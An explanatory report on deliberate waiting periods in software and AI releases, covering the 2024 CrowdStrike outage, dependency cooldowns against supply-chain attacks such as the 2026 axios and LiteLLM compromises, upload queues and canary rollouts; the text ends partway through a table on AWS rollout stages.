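# Waiting periods as a safety measure in AI deployment

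## What is a deliberate waiting period, and how could one make a release safer?

A deliberate waiting period is a planned interval in which somebody holds back a finished release, or limits who can use it, for safety. The release may be a software package, an operating-system update, an AI model, or a new ability for an AI agent (a system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, over many steps). The wait is meant to give people time to find faults or prepare defences before everyone depends on the new version. Software engineers have long used waiting periods, and in 2026 the practice also became a serious proposal for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The drawback is that people get improvements late, including some security fixes.

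### One update, hour by hour

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows machines and watches for attacks. Besides new versions of Falcon, the company sends out small configuration files that specify which activity to look for. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, it released a file that crashed the Windows machines that were online and fetched it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had hit 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. A machine that came online at 05:30 was unharmed, but the affected machines took far longer to recover. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that about 99 per cent of Windows sensors were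 back online as of 29 July, ten days after the release.

Suppose one hospital had a rule of waiting two hours before downloading such files. At 06:09 its machines would have checked for the file, found nothing, and kept running, without anyone at the hospital needing to know about the fault.

The benefit disappears, though, if every customer follows the same rule. No machine would load the file or crash before 06:09, so CrowdStrike would have no reason to withdraw the file at 05:27. The same 8.5 million machines would crash two hours later. The hospital's wait worked because other people's machines were crashing in the meantime. If one in a hundred of the affected machines had taken the file at 04:09 while the rest waited, about 85,000 machines would have crashed in the 78 minutes before the file was withdrawn. CrowdStrike later adopted roughly that remedy. It now sends new files to a small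 group of machines first and then to successively wider groups, pausing at each stage to collect data.

### Who waits, and who goes first

The hospital's imaginary rule is a small version of a dependency cooldown, in which a user of third-party software ignores any release published less than a set time ago. William Woodruff's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025) popularised the name, but the practice is older. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2019, when an updating tool called Renovate added the option because of a rule at npm, the JavaScript package registry. npm lets authors unpublish a package within 72 hours, which could leave a project that had adopted the package straight away unable to build. The cooldowns that arrived in 2025 and 2026 are instead meant to protect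 against supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust and install. Seven days is the most common setting among the early adopters in the study. Tanaka and colleagues also distinguish a cooldown from ordinary update lag, where developers fall behind because they are inattentive or reluctant.

When some users wait before installing a new release, those without a cooldown are still exposed. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to this, describing the people who install first as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". The essay instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds each package for a time after publication before distributing it to anyone. Scanners and volunteers can examine the package during the delay. The registry can also notify the package's maintainers that a release is coming, which matters because in most supply-chain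 attacks the maintainers never authorised the release. The essay cites as a precedent Debian, a free operating system whose packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" distribution. Debian is an imperfect precedent, since users of its "unstable" branch get the packages earlier.

A queue spares the accidental testers, but it also removes the evidence from the problems they would have run into, and a fault that appears only in real use could go undetected during the queue. The essay's claim that a queue achieves what cooldowns do "without any of the problems" therefore seems too strong.

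A canary release exposes a new version to limited real use. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as putting a change into only part of a service, for a limited time, and judging from the results whether to go on. A small share of users or machines gets the new version, the rest stay on the old one, and engineers compare the two. This is usually quick, and *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, gives an expected duration of minutes or hours. A staged rollout widens access in several steps, with a check before each. The time a version must spend at one stage before moving on is its soak time.

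The makeup of the small first group matters for fairness as well as statistics. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* points out that under cooldowns, this group tends to be whoever starts work first after a release at midnight UTC, which means developers in Asia and Australia. The post proposes that each project compute a number *h* from its own identity and the package's, and wait 14 × √*h* days. The post describes this as biased towards early adoption, but if *h* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula favours later adoption. About 0.5 per cent of projects would install within a day and a quarter within a week, which is arguably better for catching faults.

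During a hold before release, only testers can use the model. They may be employees, outside examiners or volunteers. As a current example, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up.

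Early access for defenders gives people access based on what they are likely to do with the release. Those who secure systems get a powerful model first, while the public, including attackers, waits. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

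A waiting period can also apply to the developer's own researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Developers could not use a new frontier model to help improve future ones for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Since such a rule restricts only one use of the model, outsiders could in principle be working with it before the developer's researchers are allowed to use it to build its successors.

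### What the time is for

Waiting periods have different purposes, and people can easily defend one kind with an argument that applies to another.

A cooldown gives others time to discover a fault. The person who waits needs no plan or particular skill, but the cooldown only helps if someone else is using or examining the release.

A hold before release mostly gives time for planned tests, which don't need ordinary users and take a known length of time. These tests find only the kinds of faults they were written to check for, so a longer hold doesn't help if nobody has written the right test. The type of configuration file that brought down the Windows machines had passed a stress test on 5 March 2024. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases for it all put a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the field that later caused the crash. Running those cases for another month would not have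 exposed the fault, but adding one with a real value in that field would have.

Early access gives defenders time to prepare, even though the release may have no fault, since a model that finds security holes for anyone who asks is working as intended. The nearest precedent is the custom by which a researcher who discovers a flaw tells the vendor and keeps quiet for 90 days, with a possible 30 more. According to Landolt and colleagues, this custom relies on attackers not already knowing of the flaw, on the vendor producing a repair before attackers rediscover it, and on users having time to update before attackers work out the flaw from the repair. AI makes each of these conditions harder to meet. From a mathematical model of a laboratory, a defender and an attacker, Landolt and colleagues conclude that the head start now has to come from access to the AI model itself. In their analysis,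 the defender gains from the gap between the two sides' capabilities, so giving both sides the same better tool may not help the defender. The benefit of early access therefore depends on attackers staying a generation behind during the window.

### When waiting leads to discovery

A waiting period catches a fault only if the fault causes a problem before the period ends. The July crash came from a mismatch in the Falcon program, where one part expected 21 pieces of input and another supplied 20. CrowdStrike had shipped that mismatch on 28 February. The four configuration files it released in March and April did not use the twenty-first field, and all four worked normally. The fault was in place for 142 days before a file triggered it. CrowdStrike already let customers run the program one or two versions behind the latest, but a customer who waited a month to install February's version would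 have been falsely reassured by a month without problems and then installed the same mismatch.

Somebody also has to monitor the new version during the waiting period, separately from the old one. In Google's worked example, a new version fails 20 per cent of requests but receives only 5 per cent of the traffic, so the error rate for the whole service rises to just 1 per cent. The problem is barely visible on a graph of the whole service but obvious on one that separates the two versions.

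Any warning sign that appears during the wait must then reach someone who can act on it. This did not happen with Microsoft's Windows 10 update of October 2018. Microsoft began cautiously, offering the update only to people who clicked "check for updates", and paused it after two days because some users had lost files. Microsoft put the losses at 0.01 per cent of installations in *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018). But according to Windows Central's *Microsoft prepares 'rerelease' of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update*, volunteer testers had reported the same loss months earlier, in numbers too small for Microsoft to notice. Fortune (2018) relayed a similar explanation. Most testers were moving from one test build to the next, whereas the loss mainly affected people upgrading from an older version. Microsoft's system for sorting reports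 gave less weight to a few people losing their documents than to many people with a minor complaint. Microsoft responded by letting testers mark how severe a problem was.

Finally, it must still be possible to withdraw the release. Rollback, which returns users to the previous version, helps people who have not yet installed the release more than those who have. Microsoft pulled the update within days but could not guarantee that anyone would recover their deleted files. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within 78 minutes, but its customers still had to repair crashed machines.

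### The distribution of detection times

How much a wait catches depends on detection time, the time *T* from a faulty release to the moment somebody able to act recognises the fault. Some faults take minutes and some take years. A window of length *w* catches the share of failures whose detection time is shorter than *w*:

*F*(*w*) = P(*T* < *w*)

Strictly, there must also be time left to withdraw the release before the window closes.

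Suppose, as an invented example, that ten failures are detected after 1 hour, 3 hours, 5 hours, 14 hours, 2 days, 4 days, 11 days, 60 days, 200 days and 1,200 days. A one-day waiting period would catch four of them. A seven-day period would catch six, but it would also delay every good release by six more days. Catching a seventh would take more than 11 days, and catching an eighth more than 60. The median detection time is three days and the mean is about 148, so an "average detection time" is a poor guide to how long to wait.

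*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of malicious packages in public registries, found that they stayed available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them, with a median of 67 days and a maximum of 1,216. A seven-day cooldown would have ended before more than half of them were reported. The case for cooldowns rests on attacks against widely used packages, which people usually spot within hours. Those attacks are caught sooner because many people use a popular package and automated scanners check it the same day, while the package that lasted 1,216 days was an abandoned one that somebody had taken over.

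Accidental weaknesses take even longer to become known. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable version and the publication of the vulnerability. Any cooldown that a working project could tolerate would end long before most such vulnerabilities were published.

The formula also treats *T* as fixed, but the imaginary two-hour rule showed that it is not. Detection depends on exposure, which is how much a release has been used, measured in users, requests or hours. When more people wait, exposure builds up more slowly, so the whole distribution of *T* shifts later unless scanners or testers make up the difference.

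### Where AI models differ

Engineers already use these methods on AI models. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes canary releases and stepwise shifts of traffic, with a soak time and an automatic rollback if an alarm goes off. Its examples of problems are slow responses and high error rates. Alarms for those problems would not catch a language model that gives dangerous medical advice promptly and without returning an error.

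A chatbot's behaviour also varies with what people type. According to Google's guidance, the more alike the requests are, the less traffic a canary needs. Chatbot users send nearly every kind of request, so a short trial may miss a fault that only a rare request triggers.

Even when a fault does appear, people may not agree that it is one. Google concedes that what counts as a problem "isn't always objective" for an ordinary web service, where the hard case is a request that takes 10 per cent longer. It is much harder to decide whether a model flatters its users too much or refuses too readily, and someone has to decide before any monitoring system can count the cases.

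If a company runs a model only on its own servers, it can bring back the old version when the new one causes problems. If it publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy and run it indefinitely, so any waiting period has to come before publication.

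## Do dependency cooldowns stop malicious software releases?

A dependency cooldown would have protected its users from most of the well-known hijacked releases of 2024 to 2026, often with days to spare. It offers much less protection against malicious packages that hardly anyone installs. It is also unclear how well cooldowns would work if nearly everyone used them, because that depends on whether scanners or victims find the malware.

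### How one stolen account infects thousands of machines

A hijack begins when an attacker gets the credentials for publishing a popular package. This happened in March 2026 to axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests that has over 100 million downloads a week (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026). Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, passed on the lead maintainer's account of the attack. Someone posing as a company founder invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting with what looked like a group of colleagues. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that some software was out of date and installed the missing piece. It was a remote access trojan, which the attacker used to get the maintainer's npm credentials.

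The attacker then publishes a new version. Andrew Nesbitt's survey of cooldown tools points out that anyone can install it within seconds from npm or from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Many projects accept any sufficiently recent version of a package instead of naming an exact one. Their package manager, the program that fetches and installs packages, therefore picks up the malicious version without anyone deciding to upgrade. Daniel Hnyk examined 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models and that attackers hijacked in the same month. The version rules of 88 per cent of them allowed the malicious releases, according to *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026).

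Bots that update dependencies can shorten the delay further. Dependabot, GitHub's bot, checks for new versions and proposes them to a project's developers. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which 56 per cent of Dependabot's configured checks ran daily and other automated tools merged about 8 per cent of its proposals.

Malware can run as soon as a machine installs the package. In the axios attack, it contacted the attacker's server within two seconds of the install command, according to the security company StepSecurity. Removing the package an hour later does not recover passwords that were already stolen. If those include another developer's publishing credentials, the attacker can hijack more packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this cycle as continuing for as long as it yields new credentials.

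With a cooldown, the package manager ignores versions that were published too recently and picks the newest of the rest. On 31 March, a package manager with a seven-day cooldown would have skipped the malicious axios releases and chosen the newest version from before 24 March. npm removed the malicious releases within seven days, so they would never have become eligible.

Many projects also use a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package. A locked project keeps installing the same code until somebody updates the file, so a cooldown matters only at that moment. PyPI recommends using both a lock file and a cooldown.

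### Ten attacks, eight of them over within a week

The usual evidence for cooldowns is William Woodruff's review of ten prominent supply-chain attacks from 2024 and 2025. It argues, according to Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026), that attackers may prepare for weeks or months but usually have less than a week between publishing the malicious version and being detected. That window was shorter than seven days in eight of the ten attacks. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped nine, according to a passage quoted by the blogger insanitybit (2025). The exception was xz, a backdoor that went unnoticed for five weeks.

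Woodruff describes this as an 80 to 90 per cent reduction in exposure, but ten cases can't support that much precision. Even in a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. Woodruff instead picked prominent attacks, and an attack usually becomes prominent because somebody caught it while many people were using the package. The figure also gives an attack that hit a handful of people the same weight as one that hit thousands.

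insanitybit has a different objection, which is that the ten attackers were operating in a world where most targets updated quickly. If cooldowns became standard, attackers might change their methods, and "we lack counterfactuals" for that world. This seems right, but it bears more on whether everyone should adopt cooldowns than on whether one more project should. A single project's cooldown barely changes an attacker's incentives.

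### Axios, LiteLLM and a worm

The axios attack lasted about three hours. The times below (in UTC) come mostly from the maintainer's post-mortem, as copied by Solar Designer. The two scanner detections come from the security company Socket and from Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attacker publishes plain-crypto-js, a harmless copy of a real cryptography library |
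| 23:59 | The attacker publishes a new version of it containing malware |
| 31 March, 00:05 | Socket's scanner flags that version |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes an axios release that installs plain-crypto-js |
| About 01:00 | The attacker does the same on an older branch of axios. Users start reporting the problem, and the attacker deletes their reports from the compromised account |
| 01:04 | Sonatype flags the axios releases |
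| 01:38 | Another axios contributor warns the community and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes the malicious axios releases |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js |

Socket's scanner flagged the malicious component about 15 minutes before the first malicious axios release was published. People could still install that release for almost three hours, because a private company's warning does not remove anything from npm. Sonatype's customers had automatic blocking, but everyone else was safe only if npm removed the release before they updated. A cooldown of even half a day would have kept them from installing it.

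The LiteLLM attack a week earlier began with a compromised copy of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. The compromised copy had access to the publishing passwords stored on the same system. A cooldown on LiteLLM's own tools might therefore have prevented the attack, and the company said afterwards that it would add one.

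The attackers published one malicious version of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and a second at 10:52. At 10:58 a code editor on an engineer's laptop at the company FutureSearch downloaded the second version. The engineer had not requested it; an editor plugin depended on LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* describes what followed. By 11:09 the laptop was running about 11,000 processes, and the engineer forced it to restart. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, which at first attributed the crash to its own processes but identified the malware at 11:40. At 11:58 the engineer confirmed that PyPI was still distributing the infected file and emailed the registry's security team.

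The laptop crashed only because the attackers had made a mistake. Their code ran every time Python started, and it started Python itself, so copies kept multiplying until the machine froze. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought the malware would otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer (InfoQ, 2026). LiteLLM's short window was therefore partly luck, and it would be risky to expect one as short with a careful attacker.

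Sources differ on how long the malicious packages were available. According to PyPI, 1 hour 19 minutes passed between upload and the first report, and 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, with over 119,000 downloads. Dholakia and Jaff put the packages' time online at about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures fit the other evidence better. FutureSearch downloaded a fresh infected copy 66 minutes after that version appeared, so it was still available then. PyPI's timing also puts the first report at 11:58, 79 minutes after the 10:39 upload, which is exactly the time of FutureSearch's email.

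Attackers got into LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the breach to a key that the company had accidentally published in May and never revoked. The malicious release appeared at 11:40 UTC, the company noticed it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze it by 13:23. In that time people downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were trying out stolen cloud credentials.

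Package worms speed up malicious releases by stealing publishing credentials from the machines they infect and using them to publish infected versions of more packages. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* reports that on 11 May 2026 a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm pushed 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. LiteLLM, which was checking whether it had been hit, reported that the wider campaign researchers uncovered that day covered over 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. Nobody can review 84 releases in six minutes, but a project with a cooldown would not have needed anyone to, because all 84 would have been too new to install.

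### Why an older study found months instead of hours

These windows are much shorter than the median of 67 days that Ohm and colleagues reported in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* in 2020. Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of package involved. PyPI says most of the malware it receives arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, in the hope that someone will mistype a name or follow a bad link. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. The LiteLLM and axios attackers, by contrast, put malware into packages that many people were already installing.

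A rough calculation shows how much the difference in popularity could matter. LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes come to about 780 a minute. FutureSearch's laptop fetched the malware six minutes after its upload, so at that rate there had been about 4,700 downloads when the copy that led to the first report arrived. An obscure package with 20 downloads a day would take almost eight months to reach the same number. Real detection is far messier than counting to 4,700, but the calculation gives the right order of magnitude for both pictures without assuming that anybody became more vigilant between 2020 and 2026. (Scanners have probably improved as well, which would shorten both.)

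Someone who already uses axios gets the malicious release through an update, which a cooldown delays. But someone who mistypes a package name gets whatever package has that name, and if it has been there for 67 days, a seven-day cooldown won't block it. Cooldowns protect against bad versions of packages that people already trust, so a project needs some other check when it adds a package for the first time.

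### Who has a cooldown now

Package managers and update bots have added cooldowns quickly. Five JavaScript package managers did so within six months, and by autumn 2026 all three major Python installers had the option. Nesbitt counted at least fourteen names for the setting. Defaults vary a lot, and most package managers leave the length to the user.

| Tool | What it handles | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
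| Dependabot | Proposed updates on GitHub | 3 days by default |
| Renovate, "best practices" settings | Proposed updates | 3 days by default, for npm packages |
| Snyk | Proposed upgrades | 21 days, which users cannot change |
| VS Code | Automatic updates of editor extensions | 2 hours by default, with some trusted publishers exempt |
| gem.coop | Ruby packages | 48 hours, for users who choose its cooldown address |
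| npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun, pip, uv, Poetry, Bundler | Installation | The user can set one |

The most important of these changes is probably Dependabot's. In July 2026, GitHub announced a default three-day cooldown (quoted in Willison, *dependency-cooldowns*, 14 July 2026). Before July, users had to find the cooldown setting and turn it on, but it now applies unless they turn it off. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that Dependabot accounts for more than 65 per cent of dependency management activity on GitHub.

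Few projects had turned on a cooldown. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, choosing those that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, 135 of them (about 9 per cent) adopted a cooldown. These are some of the most visible open-source projects, so adoption among ordinary ones may well have been lower.

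Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 adoptions with an identifiable motive. It was the only motive in 75, and 43 of those followed a warning from a security linter, a tool that checks configuration files for risky settings. One such linter, zizmor, flags Dependabot configurations with a cooldown of less than seven days. This may help explain why 64 per cent of the general delays in the study were exactly seven days. If so, the popularity of a seven-day delay reflects the linter's threshold more than each project's own assessment. Fewer than 10 per cent of configurations set separate delays for major, minor and patch releases.

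### Ways around a cooldown

The simplest way to bypass a cooldown is to install a package by hand. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, the Cal Paterson essay that proposed upload queues, gives the example of a developer who has configured a cooldown for a project but then installs LiteLLM with a single command outside the project, where its settings do not apply. PyPI therefore advises developers to set cooldowns for the whole machine. Dependabot's default does not solve this problem because it covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes, not packages that people install locally.

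A launcher for the editor plugin fetched the latest LiteLLM automatically, without FutureSearch's engineer typing a command. A cooldown that covers only the packages a project names directly would also have missed this, because LiteLLM was a dependency of a dependency. pnpm and Bundler apply their cooldowns to indirect dependencies as well. AI agents that install packages while they work raise the same problem.

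A cooldown also needs an accurate publication date. Most registries record a single upload time, but code from a version-control system may have a commit date and a release date that are months apart. For GitHub Actions, which are small reusable programs that run in build systems, Dependabot measures the cooldown from the commit date. In Nesbitt's example, a version committed 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown immediately. An attacker who controls a repository could presumably exploit this.

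Simple mistakes can also disable a cooldown. Tanaka and colleagues found one repository that used "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4" in its Dependabot settings. Dependabot treated a missing value as zero at the time, so the project's updates were not delayed.

The last loophole is the deliberate exemption that Dependabot and Renovate make for security fixes, since delaying those is also risky. insanitybit suggests that an attacker could hijack a package and then announce a vulnerability in the previous version, so that users rush to install the malicious one as a fix. In a discussion of the same idea under Brockmeier's article, one reader pointed out that anybody can issue a vulnerability notice, and another replied that a notice is "a big flare" that few attackers would want over their malware. Both seem right, since the trick would get past the cooldown but would also draw the attention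 of the people most likely to inspect the release.

### Do cooldown users free-ride?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* accepts that a cooldown is modestly useful to whoever uses one. Paterson objects to free-riding as a community practice, calling it "individually rational, collectively bonkers".

Woodruff answered that cooldown users free-ride on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly. Brockmeier quotes this reply, along with Woodruff's concession that Paterson's argument is "directionally accurate". A commenter on Scott Takes' case for phased rollouts also argued that finding malware is good marketing for a scanner company. On this view, nobody needs to be infected for malware to be found, because scanners check each new package as soon as it appears.

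The axios attack of March 2026 supports Woodruff's reply, because a scanner flagged the malware before the first bad axios release. The LiteLLM attack that month counts against it, because the first report to PyPI came from a victim, and only after the victim's laptop crashed. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users in all.

Some automated detection also works only after someone has installed the malicious release. StepSecurity has one tool that analyses packages and another that monitors build machines for unusual network traffic. The second tool detected axios contacting the attacker's server from several projects' builds, which had already installed the malware. If every project waited, this kind of monitor could not detect a malicious release until the wait was over.

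Another defence of cooldowns, made by a reader in a discussion of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, is that they resemble a gradual rollout in which people choose when to update. The reader added that no registry or other user has to cooperate. But PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs were fetching the latest version each time, and it is hard to believe that everyone behind those installs had considered the risk and chosen to go first.

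Paterson's argument also leaves out a benefit that cooldown users provide to everyone else. With a worm, each infected maintainer can infect others. Suppose that each infected maintainer's machine leads, on average, to *R* more, and that a share *c* of maintainers wait long enough for registries to remove the infected versions. The average falls to

*R* × (1 − *c*)

and the outbreak shrinks if this is below 1. If *R* were 4, more than three quarters of maintainers would have to wait. This is the arithmetic of vaccination, and it means that maintainers with cooldowns protect people without them. The protection is only partial. The TanStack attackers first got in through a flaw in how the project's build system handled outside contributions, which a cooldown would not have fixed.

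### What happens if everyone waits

Suppose scanners, registry staff and maintainers would between them discover a share *S*(*w*) of malicious releases within a waiting period of length *w*, without anyone being infected. Suppose victims would discover a share *U*(*w*). If the two are independent, the share caught in time is

1 − (1 − *S*(*w*)) × (1 − *U*(*w*))

If everyone waits, there are no victims during the waiting period, so *U*(*w*) is zero and the share caught is just *S*(*w*). A universal cooldown therefore works only as well as the scanners. Without scanners or an alert maintainer, it only postpones the infections, as a universal two-hour wait would have postponed CrowdStrike's crashes.

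Woodruff's December follow-up gave two answers to this worry, according to Brockmeier. One was that security companies, maintainers and registries all have reasons to look for malware before users install it. The other was that universal adoption is unrealistic, because some people will always want the newest version. The second answer leaves open how many of these early users would be needed to catch malware.

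The LiteLLM figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly somebody would notice malware without scanners. With installs at their full rate, the release took about six minutes to reach somebody who would notice and investigate. If only one install in ten went ahead immediately, the same number of downloads would take about an hour. The table extends this to smaller groups, assuming that everyone else has a seven-day cooldown. The last column is for malware without the bug that crashed the laptop, assuming purely for illustration that somebody would notice it only after a hundred times as many downloads.

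| Who installs immediately | Time to reach someone who notices: LiteLLM's malware | The same, for malware a hundred times quieter |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 1 hour | 4 days |
| 1 in 100 | 10 hours | After the cooldown ends |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 days | After the cooldown ends |
| Nobody | After the cooldown ends | After the cooldown ends |

These times exclude about an hour for the investigation and 72 minutes for PyPI to respond, neither of which depends on how many people wait. Woodruff's second answer holds up well for noisy malware. A seven-day cooldown would still work if only one install in 1,000 went ahead without waiting, so a small number of enthusiasts would be enough. For quiet malware, the cooldown would fail much sooner, when the share going ahead fell to around one in 17. The quiet case is more worrying because attackers can fix the bugs that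 make their malware noisy.

Having fewer early installers also doesn't reduce the number of victims before discovery. If it takes 4,700 downloads for somebody to notice, there will be 4,700 downloads whether they take six minutes or four days. A cooldown helps afterwards, because fewer people install the release while someone investigates and the registry responds. In the LiteLLM case, most of the 119,000 downloads came during that period. A fairer version of both Paterson's complaint and Woodruff's defence is that a cooldown doesn't spare the first victims but can prevent most of the later ones.

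With good scanners, detection depends little on how many people have installed a release. Socket, for example, flagged the axios component six and a half minutes after its upload. But we cannot estimate *S*(*w*) from the known successes, because malware that every scanner missed and no victim noticed is not on anyone's list. Attackers can also run some of the same scanners and keep adjusting their code until it passes. Longer waits would help very little unless scanners and human reviewers keep examining a release after the first hour.

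The registry must also act on what the scanners find, and PyPI has started to automate this. When attackers hijacked the telnyx package in the same campaign that hit LiteLLM, reports from trusted users triggered a quarantine without any action by PyPI's staff. The quarantine came 3 hours 42 minutes after upload, and over half of that time passed after the first report. A three-day cooldown would easily cover that delay, but a project that updates quickly would be exposed.

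### Making the registry wait instead

An upload queue also covers manual installs, since nobody can install a package that the registry has not yet released. It removes the fourteen settings and the spelling mistakes as well. A queue catches the same scanner-detectable malware as a universal cooldown, but it also protects people who would have forgotten to configure a cooldown.

A queue would also make stolen credentials less useful, because the real maintainers would hear about a release while it was still waiting. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the malicious release went out at 4:40 a.m. in California, and the company later had to wake the people who could remove its Docker images. With even a one-day queue, the maintainers could have read the notification that morning and cancelled the release.

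The same attack exposes a weakness in some of the alternatives that insanitybit prefers to cooldowns, such as cryptographic proof of where and how a package was built. LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March. In October the attacker took over the accounts of the organisation's owner and two engineers, pointed the official release system at a malicious repository, and used one account to start the release and another to approve it. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built and signed the malware, so the valid signature proved only that the package had come through the usual route. insanitybit's other main proposal, to stop packages from reading files and using the network during installation, does not depend on signatures, but malware that waits until someone runs the program would require restrictions at that stage too.

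The notification has to reach someone the attacker does not control, because a registry that notified only the account behind the upload would often be notifying the attacker. In the axios attack, the attacker used the lead maintainer's account to delete users' warnings, and another contributor got through to npm. During the March attack on LiteLLM, the owner's account closed the public discussion as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with spam, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

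Debian delays packages by 2 to 10 days, depending partly on the urgency of the upload and whether the package has automated tests. Its security team can speed up exceptions. Language registries would need something similar for urgent fixes, but readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that if maintainers could skip the queue, anyone with a maintainer's password could too. One reader also objected that a feature requiring changes to four small libraries that depend on each other might have to go through the queue four times. One suggestion was to let people install a queued version by specifying its exact number, so that only automatic updates have to wait.

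Paterson suggests letting companies in a hurry pay for a faster manual review, which would help fund the registry's security work. The automated checks would still run in full. This might work for large vendors, but outside reviewers would have less time to inspect paying customers' releases than everyone else's, and commercial packages would be attractive targets for hijackers.

Woodruff agrees that upload queues would be preferable to cooldowns, but thinks instant distribution will be hard to take away now that developers expect it. As of Brockmeier's April 2026 article, PyPI and similar registries had announced no plans for an upload queue. Among the tools in Nesbitt's survey, the Ruby server gem.coop comes closest to one because the server itself holds back new packages for 48 hours, but only for users who choose that address.

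A phased rollout helps against malware that only real use would reveal, while a queue does not. If LiteLLM's users had followed Scott Takes' 14-day formula, again without scanners, malware as noisy as the March version would have reached its 4,700th download after about 32 hours. Fewer than 1 per cent of projects would have been eligible by then, and even with time added for investigation and removal, total downloads would have been under 6,000 instead of 119,000. Malware a hundred times quieter would have taken just over six days to find, with about a fifth of projects eligible. That is far worse, but still better than a universal seven-day cooldown without scanners, which would have exposed everyone within minutes of ending.

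A gradual rollout still requires some developers to install each release first, though not the same developers for every package. A registry could combine a rollout with a queue by holding each release for a day or two of scanning, then making it available to more projects over time. Scanners could then find malware before anyone installs the release, and the small group of users who install it first could catch some of what the scanners miss.

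## How much does a canary release or staged rollout catch?

A canary release is good at catching faults that hit many users quickly and show up in something engineers are measuring, but poor at catching faults that are rare, slow or hard to notice. Three very large outages in 2024 and 2025 came from faults of the first kind, which a canary would almost certainly have caught. The companies used staged rollouts for their code, but the outages came from data updates, which they did not stage.

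### How the procedure works

Engineers first choose who gets the new version and for how long. Google advises making the group big enough, and the trial long enough, to represent the whole service. Some services slow down only under heavy load, which an overnight canary would miss. The release schedule also limits the length of the trial, because a team that releases every day cannot run each canary for a week without overlapping them. Google advises against overlaps because the results are hard to separate.

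In a canary release, the old and new versions run side by side. Engineers could instead switch everyone over and compare the results before and after, but people use a service differently from day to day. A Monday release might look bad only because engineers are comparing a working day with a weekend. Running both versions at once removes most of this problem, but the two often share databases and networks. A bad canary can degrade the old version too, and then the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore suggests also checking the service against a fixed standard.

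The engineers also have to choose which measures to compare. Google suggests no more than about a dozen, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good measures for a website. Processor use is less useful because it can rise without harming anyone. The period each measure covers also has to fit within the trial. A 30-minute canary judged on errors per hour can fail because of errors that happened before it started.

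If the results stay normal throughout the soak time, the new version goes to a larger group; otherwise, the old version comes back. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described its stages in comments to NIST, the US standards agency. AWS divides its service into Regions, clusters of data centres in different parts of the world.

| Stage | Where the new version runs | Minimum soak time |
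|---|---|---|
| Start of every wave | One machine, usually with at most 10 per cent of the local requests | 1 hour |
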